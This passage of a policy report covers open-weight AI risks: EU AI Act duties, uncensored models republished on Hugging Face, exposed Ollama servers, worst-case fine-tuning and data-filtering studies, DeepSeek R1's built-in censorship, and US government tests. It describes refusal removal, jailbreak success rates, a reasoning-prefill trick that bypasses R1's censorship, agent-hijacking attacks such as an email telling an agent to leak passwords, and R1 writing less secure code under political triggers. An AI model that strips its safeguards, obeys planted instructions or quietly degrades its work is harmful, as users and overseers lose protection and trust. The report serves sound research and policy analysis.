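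If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider. The Commission justifies shifting responsibility for large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how they would change the risk. This implies that a developer releasing a model with systemic risk should foresee small and obvious modifications, including the removal of refusals. The Commission can order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

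### Other ways to become responsible

A company can become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, responsibility passes to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there. Meta probably remains the provider of its recent multimodal Llama models, because it has not clearly excluded them from that market. Llama's policies withhold these models from companies and individuals based in the EU, but allow companies based elsewhere to sell products containing them to Europeans.

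The AI Act also regulates finished systems, such as an app built on a model, separately from the model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that responsibility for a high-risk system can pass to a company that adapts it or puts it to a new purpose. A recruitment firm that used Llama to rank job applicants could take on these duties without doing any training. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so removing refusals from a general chatbot would not by itself make it high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed most high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028. Mayer Brown's summary of the amendment mentions no change to the one-third test.

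Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned companies from putting an AI system on the European market without reasonable measures to stop it creating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers images, video and audio. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it applies to general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards as well as to purpose-built "nudifier" apps. A company that strips the safeguards from an open image model and sells access to it could therefore break the law however little computing power it used.

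The ban would not cover most text models, even those that no longer refuse any request. It applies to systems, so it is less clear how it affects someone who uploads only altered weights, without an app to run them. Many uploaders are hobbyists, and under the Act a model is put on the market only as part of a commercial activity, although the model itself can be free.

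## Open-weight models republished without their refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals at low cost through training or editing, regardless of the licence. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers from the university and the security group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that all of their safeguards could be defeated. Many people who remove a model's refusals publish the result as an *uncensored model* for others to download.

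Uncensored models still refuse some requests. A study by Sokhansanj, cited in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

### What 10a Labs counted

The research firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360:

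| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Blends of uncensored models with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

A compressed copy stores the model's numbers less precisely. The file is smaller, so the model can run on a laptop or a home graphics card, usually with some loss of quality. People had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but the number varied widely. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each.

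Most of the people who remove refusals from models do not make the compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, of whom 61% had published only one and 24% also made compressed copies. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest, which takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work, made 36%. Uncensored models make up 80% and 74% of the output of the two largest accounts, but only 6% for the third-largest, which converts models of every kind.

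Production of uncensored models sped up after a tool that automates the removal of refusals appeared in November 2025. Producers had published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Other or unidentified methods accounted for the remaining 150 or so a month, well above the old rate, so the tool may not explain the whole increase.

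Chinese models have become a common starting point for uncensored versions. They were the basis for 1% of new uncensored repositories (online folders that hold a model or program) in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their quarterly share has since been between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, 38% of the repositories were based on Chinese models and 57% on Western ones. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 80% of the Chinese total, and Meta's Llama made up about half of the Western total. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability, since several leading producers still work mainly with Western models.

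### The applications built on them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

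The malicious category covers applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, as well as those whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The latter group is broad and may include unpleasant but legal material. Only nine of the 1,643 projects were dedicated malware generators. The projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, which work like bookmarks. That averages about seven each, so most of the projects probably had small audiences.

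Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that lets people easily download and run models on their own computers. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, largely because it is easy to get through Ollama. Convenience therefore seems to matter more to developers than how many uncensored models exist.

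### Why copies outlast the original

Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A second person posts three compressed versions of it there. A third adds one of these to Ollama's library, and a programmer in another country builds a chatbot that downloads it from that library. If Hugging Face deletes the hobbyist's upload, the compressed versions remain on the second person's account. Deleting those as well would not affect the copy in Ollama's library, which Hugging Face does not control, or the files already on people's computers. Someone could also take the developer's original model and remove its refusals again.

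One of the three largest copying accounts, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The firm says copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

10a Labs suggests that acting against a few large copying accounts would reduce availability more than pursuing over a thousand producers. That is probably true in the short term, but compressing a model is routine work that others could take over, and the same accounts also serve users with legitimate reasons for wanting a smaller model. Commercial services also depend on this network. One company commissioned its own uncensored model, and community accounts then published 73 copies of it.

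The study counts repositories rather than users, so a model that nobody has downloaded counts as much as a popular one. Several compressed copies may also come from the same original. GPT-5 did the classifying in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand to measure its errors, which makes the 25% figure in particular uncertain. The study also missed private repositories and Chinese sites such as ModelScope and Gitee, so the true number of uncensored models could be considerably higher, especially in China.

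### Self-hosted models open to the internet

To survey models that people were running, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days for computers running Ollama that accepted requests from anyone. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can expose it by changing one setting. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). Many were short-lived, and the scans detected 36% of the hosts only once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of all observations.

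At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of the instructions they could read might enable harmful activity, which is a much broader category.

The figure of 201 also counts instructions rather than altered weights. A model whose refusals have been removed doesn't need an instruction to ignore them, and an intact model may refuse despite the instruction. The survey also could not find private systems that their owners had secured, and a ministry that wanted to hide its work would presumably use a secured system.

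Exposed hosts create a separate risk, because strangers can use them. A criminal could use a small company's computer to write thousands of scam emails, and the company would unknowingly pay for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other software. SentinelOne often could not tell who was responsible for a host. The problem may be growing. In October, *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reported that exposed AI-related infrastructure of all kinds had risen by 63% in nine months.

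Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, said in response to the survey that developers are not responsible for every later misuse of an open model, but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them, Carrier Management reported. Developers have to do much of that work before they release a model.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous they could become. Developers had usually tested open models by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this reveals little about what an attacker could do after changing the weights.

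The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team removed almost all refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, without reducing its general ability. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

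In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 on every hacking test. Neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising ideas.

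According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The study's training data was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Most tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged its own model against it. A better-equipped attacker, or one using techniques invented after 2025, might draw more dangerous capabilities from the same weights. The test can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it doesn't make a published model harder to alter.

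A developer can also delay release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The new protections included systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but someone running a downloaded copy could leave these out.

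### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The filtered models mentioned at the start, which resisted 10,000 steps of malicious retraining, come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

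Their filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such terms could then go to a small classifier, which classified them as ones to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. Using both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

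The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subjects, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtering held up throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred training steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. This matters for customers abroad who adapt a model to their own language or business, because such fine-tuning can accidentally remove other safeguards.

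O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models passages containing the answers. The filtered models did well, which confirms that filtering offers less protection when a model can use search tools. A defence added after training helped, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker could run it for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, were not trained as chatbots and were tested mainly with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply fully to the most capable models.

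OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out harmful material and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, but the model still scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining biology data may have been enough for the model to learn from.

Newer studies mostly support filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and suppressed medical knowledge during training. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model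 as it did after filtering alone. Defences added after training look much weaker. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 72 runs, and in every run the model ended up more harmful than it was at release.

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Researchers still do not know which training content produces which abilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which developers want their models to keep. A ministry building files on government critics needs a model that can write database software, and filtering out that ability would make the model useless to most customers. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent offensive text, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge.

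A developer could publish a filtered model and keep a fully capable one on its own servers for approved users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a similar split for closed models. Biologists with legitimate needs could apply for the full version, but they would then depend on a foreign provider, which many customers choose open weights to avoid.

### The case for publishing weights

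Open weights help research, besides keeping data in-house and removing the risk of a foreign shutdown like that of Fable 5. Universities can examine how a model works and repeat one another's experiments, and much of the research on making refusals harder to remove depends on this. Even *Guardrails Under Test*, which warns that publishing weights could be catastrophically irreversible, calls open models one of the field's most valuable developments and argues for better safety engineering rather than fewer releases.

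Defenders of open weights can also point out that few people seem to want uncensored models. The 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found are less than 1% of the more than 1.6 million models that Jewitt and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. In the survey of exposed computers, about one in 870 hosts had instructions known to remove safeguards. Neither figure measures how much uncensored models are used, but both fit the claim that most users keep the defaults.

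This matters less for the worst harms, because a terrorist or a security service needs only one copy. For these harms, the better defence of open weights is that a new model adds risk only to the extent that it offers more help than earlier open models or search engines. In OpenAI's study, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss on most biology tests.

Models with their safeguards intact don't always refuse either. The 27 models in Tech Against Terrorism's test, nearly all of which still had their safeguards, fully refused only 57% of the requests, so removing refusals adds less risk than it would if intact models always refused. The comparison with search engines is weaker, because 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what an automated web search could find.

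The argument from existing models also weakens over time. Each developer can say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open release, but after ten such releases the total increase could be large. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Those closed models were already available, but an attacker running GLM-5.2 would avoid monitoring by the closed models' developers.

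GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks with little human help. In simulated tests by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, though they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately.

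The harm is clearer with image generators. Altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A developer publishing a new image model therefore cannot assume it will be safe just because most people will use it as released.

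## DeepSeek outside China: which behaviour stays in the weights

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can train it to avoid subjects that the developer's government is sensitive about. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so they remain when the model is used abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Users outside China soon found that R1 avoided questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, even when they ran it on their own computers.

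### The app and the downloaded copy

Generative AI services offered to the public in China must "adhere to the core socialist values" and must not produce content that would "incite the splitting of the country", according to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026). *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that companies must filter content or face penalties under a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content.

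A company can comply with China's censorship rules by training the model to avoid forbidden subjects, by filtering questions and answers on its servers, or both. If a student in Lagos asks DeepSeek's app about Tiananmen Square, the question goes to DeepSeek's servers, where the company can block and record it. Chinese law can force the company to share the data it holds. Stored data can also leak, and VentureBeat notes that the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025.

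If the student downloads R1 instead, only the trained behaviour remains. A copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft may have that company's own filters.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 with 646 politically sensitive prompts, each asking for a comment on a social issue in China. The researchers sent the prompts through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. Sometimes DeepSeek's filter blocked a prompt, and the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Tests like this can't fully separate the filter's effect from the model's, because the model might also have been trained to refuse a question that the filter blocked.

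*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) also tested another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A downloaded copy clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive questions, but the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The paper gives no refusal rate for the website, and the researchers could not examine its filter. Still, most of QwQ's censorship evidently stayed on Alibaba's servers, whereas DeepSeek built far more of its censorship into R1.

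### How much censorship R1 carries

To find suitable questions, Naseh and colleagues drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then dropped any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship, and kept only the questions that R1 censored.

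They put the same questions to R1 in other languages and to related models:

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100%, because the team selected the questions this way |
| R1, Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1, Korean | 81.34% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller DeepSeek models trained on R1's answers, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

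The selection makes R1's censorship look worse in English than in the other languages, because the team never looked for questions that R1 censored in Korean but answered in English. The selection also means the first row does not show how often R1 censors political questions in general. To measure that more fairly, the team generated 30 new questions on each topic. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics. On the least censored topic, the Great Leap Forward, it censored two-thirds of the questions.

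The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so someone who runs "DeepSeek" on a laptop probably has one of the smaller versions, which are based on Qwen or Llama and have hardly any of R1's censorship. DeepSeek could have transferred more of this censorship. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the model trained on them censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

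R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of the censored English answers, it gave a stock reply favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the team asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles, so a newspaper that used it only for translation might never notice the problem in its other answers.

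R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it didn't in the censored replies. Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary. This produced full answers to 97.86% of the questions, so R1 could still answer them, much as models retain harmful knowledge that they refuse to share. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also found that R1 skipped its reasoning in almost every refusal, but concluded that this did little to cause the refusals. The added words may work because they resemble the start of R1's replies to harmless questions.

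Removing refusals does not necessarily remove political bias. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that models edited to stop refusing still answered questions about Taiwan differently depending on the Chinese script. Mainland China uses Simplified characters and Taiwan uses Traditional ones, but the words can be identical. The study cites a benchmark on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed all ten opening questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. A foreign company that tested the model only in English would learn little about its answers in either script.

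### What Perplexity and Microsoft changed

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. It identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages, according to Naseh and colleagues. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a separate test set of more than 1,000 examples. Human reviewers and other AI models judged whether the retrained model evaded questions or gave overly sanitised answers. Perplexity also checked that the model's mathematics and reasoning had not suffered.

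R1 1776 answered all 10,030 questions without censorship, but its answers were not always reliable, and some may have been invented. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of these answers with ones they had obtained from the original R1 using their opening-words trick. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Both judges were AI models that can make mistakes, and the comparison covered only sensitive questions.

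Compressing the model can also undo the retraining. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* found that a version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position when its weights were stored in eight bits each. A developer that tests only the full-precision version would miss this.

Microsoft set out to change more of R1's behaviour than Perplexity did. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a version of R1 meant to answer blocked questions and to be safer. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples covering topics on which R1 was reportedly biased, and on 110,000 examples from a public dataset that teach a model about safety and when not to comply. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry, the original R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets.

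Microsoft reports that its new model answered most of the questions R1 had blocked and did better than both R1 and R1 1776 on tests of harmful content. Perplexity's published tests measure evasion and reasoning ability, not whether R1 1776 refuses requests such as help with malware as often as R1 did. Microsoft's comparison doesn't show this either, because its model could have beaten R1 1776 even if Perplexity had left R1's safety refusals unchanged.

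The two projects show that a foreign company with the money to retrain a very large model can, at least partly, separate political censorship from safety refusals. Users then depend on that company's judgement instead of DeepSeek's, and they may lose access to the hosted version. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with companies hosting models, no provider has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, according to the service's page *MAI DS R1*.

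### The American government's tests

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Some tests concerned *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. For example, an agent sorting a company's email might read a message telling it to send out staff passwords. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates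 of 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models in one hijacking test.

When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did.

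CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so its results describe what a foreign user gets from the weights alone. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, and the classifiers around them may account for some of the difference in compliance. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a bare copy of R1 and OpenAI's service, but it is weaker evidence of how well DeepSeek trained its model to refuse.

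President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to assess Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department later suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The government had an interest in the result, so confirmation from others matters.

Other sources support some of CAISI's findings. According to VentureBeat, the security company Cisco, which is also American, reported that its jailbreaks of R1 succeeded every time. Naseh and colleagues used their own questions and found extensive political censorship. They worked at American universities and with GFW Report, a group that studies Chinese internet censorship. The figure of 12 for agent hijacking and the fourfold difference in state narratives appear to come from CAISI alone, and the second depends on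 CAISI's own list of what counts as misleading.

CAISI's later evaluations are less uniformly critical. In November 2025, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on an expanded set of political questions, so the scores are not comparable with September's. CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This suggests that an English-speaking customer could take much longer than a Chinese-speaking one to notice the model agreeing with these talking points.

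CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this newer Chinese model resisted some attacks well. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, and it withstood custom attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused to develop working exploits for software flaws when CAISI did not say the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

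*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes DeepSeek's weak safeguards to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. GLM-5.2's results suggest that the weakness had more to do with how DeepSeek trained particular models than with their country of origin. CAISI's criticisms are also somewhat more credible because it reported those results.

The UK joined the next evaluation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on hacking tests and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. This is not fully independent confirmation, because Britain is an American ally, but the UK institute has its own staff and does not answer to Lutnick.

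### Political words and insecure code

DeepSeek's censorship may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security company CrowdStrike gave R1 the same coding tasks with different background information, for example by saying that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers ran each combination of 50 tasks and 121 variations five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. They scored each result from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

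CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any of these additions, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system. The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Headlines about "50% more" insecure code refer to relative increases of this kind. The flaws included passwords written directly into programs and careless handling of user input.

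CrowdStrike also reported that, for some requests, R1 planned the code in its reasoning and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike called this a "kill switch" (Technology Decisions, *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*). If the copy of R1 was not running on DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek's filters cannot explain either result, so the cause is probably in the weights.

The reason the code got worse is much less clear. The tests cannot show intent, though VentureBeat accuses DeepSeek of "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike's researchers consider deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggest that training R1 to respond negatively to certain words may have had side effects on unrelated work. The Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues gives this some support. The more censored answers they added to the training data, the more often the model also skipped its reasoning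 on ordinary science questions.

The extra wording may also have distracted the model, or led it to imitate lower-quality code associated with certain places or groups in its training data. Neither explanation requires censorship. Chance could also account for part of the effect. Each variation had 250 tests, so the Tibetan one produced about 68 vulnerable programs instead of the usual 48, and testing 121 variations will produce some large differences by chance. But chance would not explain why, as CrowdStrike reports, the worst results came mainly from politically sensitive terms.

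Running the same tasks on R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, would help separate these explanations. If the effect disappeared, censorship would be the likely cause. Until someone does this, a company using R1 can protect itself by checking the code R1 writes for flaws, as it should with any model.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon have more say over which models reach foreign customers. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who say companies could still export restricted technology if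 they followed the rules.

According to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, as well as agents designed for uses such as national defence. The restrictions would affect more of the commercial market. They would apply to a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities ranked among the world's top ten. These thresholds are from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang.

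The draft distinguishes between using a model and obtaining the technology behind it. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. The controls would apply to a company that transferred ownership of restricted technology, licensed it abroad or installed an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

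If a foreign ministry wanted to run a Chinese model in its own building, the restrictions would cover ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is also above that size, but the ministry could download its published weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the global top ten, but the new rules would hardly affect it because DeepSeek has published the weights under the MIT licence. If DeepSeek built an improved version for the ministry and did not publish it, that version would probably need permission.

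Future open releases are less certain, because the exemption covers technology that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that Beijing wants to keep some oversight of these exports without ending them. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

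China's commerce ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The controls could stop a Chinese company from giving a powerful unpublished model to a dangerous customer. But they would not limit what people do with models whose weights are already public, or require those models to refuse anything.

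## Singapore's SEA-LION and refusals in languages other than English

Countries can adapt published weights as well as run them. Singapore has adapted American and Chinese models to create SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), a family of open models for languages such as Malay, Tamil, Thai and Burmese. When OpenAI adapted ChatGPT for Estonia, it kept control of the model and could check its refusals afterwards. An importer that adapts downloaded weights must check the refusals itself. It can accidentally weaken them, but it can also add safeguards that the original developer did not supply.

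### Why Singapore builds on foreign models

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, started the SEA-LION project in 2023. The model is one of two in a S$70 million government language model programme (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). According to Computer Weekly, the leading models of the time worked well in English and the major European languages but often poorly in those of Southeast Asia.

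Starting from someone else's model saves a lot of money. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-32B model on 36 trillion tokens, and the SEA-LION version needed about 100 billion more, or 0.3% of that. The main stage of extra training for the smaller model described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) took less than five days on 32 chips. The extra training can still improve a model substantially. On AI Singapore's own tests, the larger v4.8 model scored 56 out of 100 in Tamil, compared with 22 for the Nvidia model it came from.

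AI Singapore built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) announced a version based on Qwen, which TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) described as a switch from an American to a Chinese supplier. But AI Singapore also based a model in the same generation on Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. It then used Nvidia's Nemotron 3 for v4.8 in September 2026. Having several suppliers protects Singapore if one stops publishing weights, but it also means more safety testing, because each base model has its own refusal behaviour.

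For the first Qwen version, the developers continued pretraining on text in seven Southeast Asian languages, then trained the model on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025). Alibaba provided technical support, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model.

### Refusals before and after adaptation

AI Singapore warns in the model card for a newer Qwen version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do their own safety training. The MIT licence adds no usage policy. The model may still refuse some requests, since some of Alibaba's safety training may have survived, but the card gives no refusal rates from before or after adaptation, and AI Singapore did not test the model against adversarial prompts. A hospital in Jakarta that downloads the model would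 therefore have to find out for itself what the model refuses.

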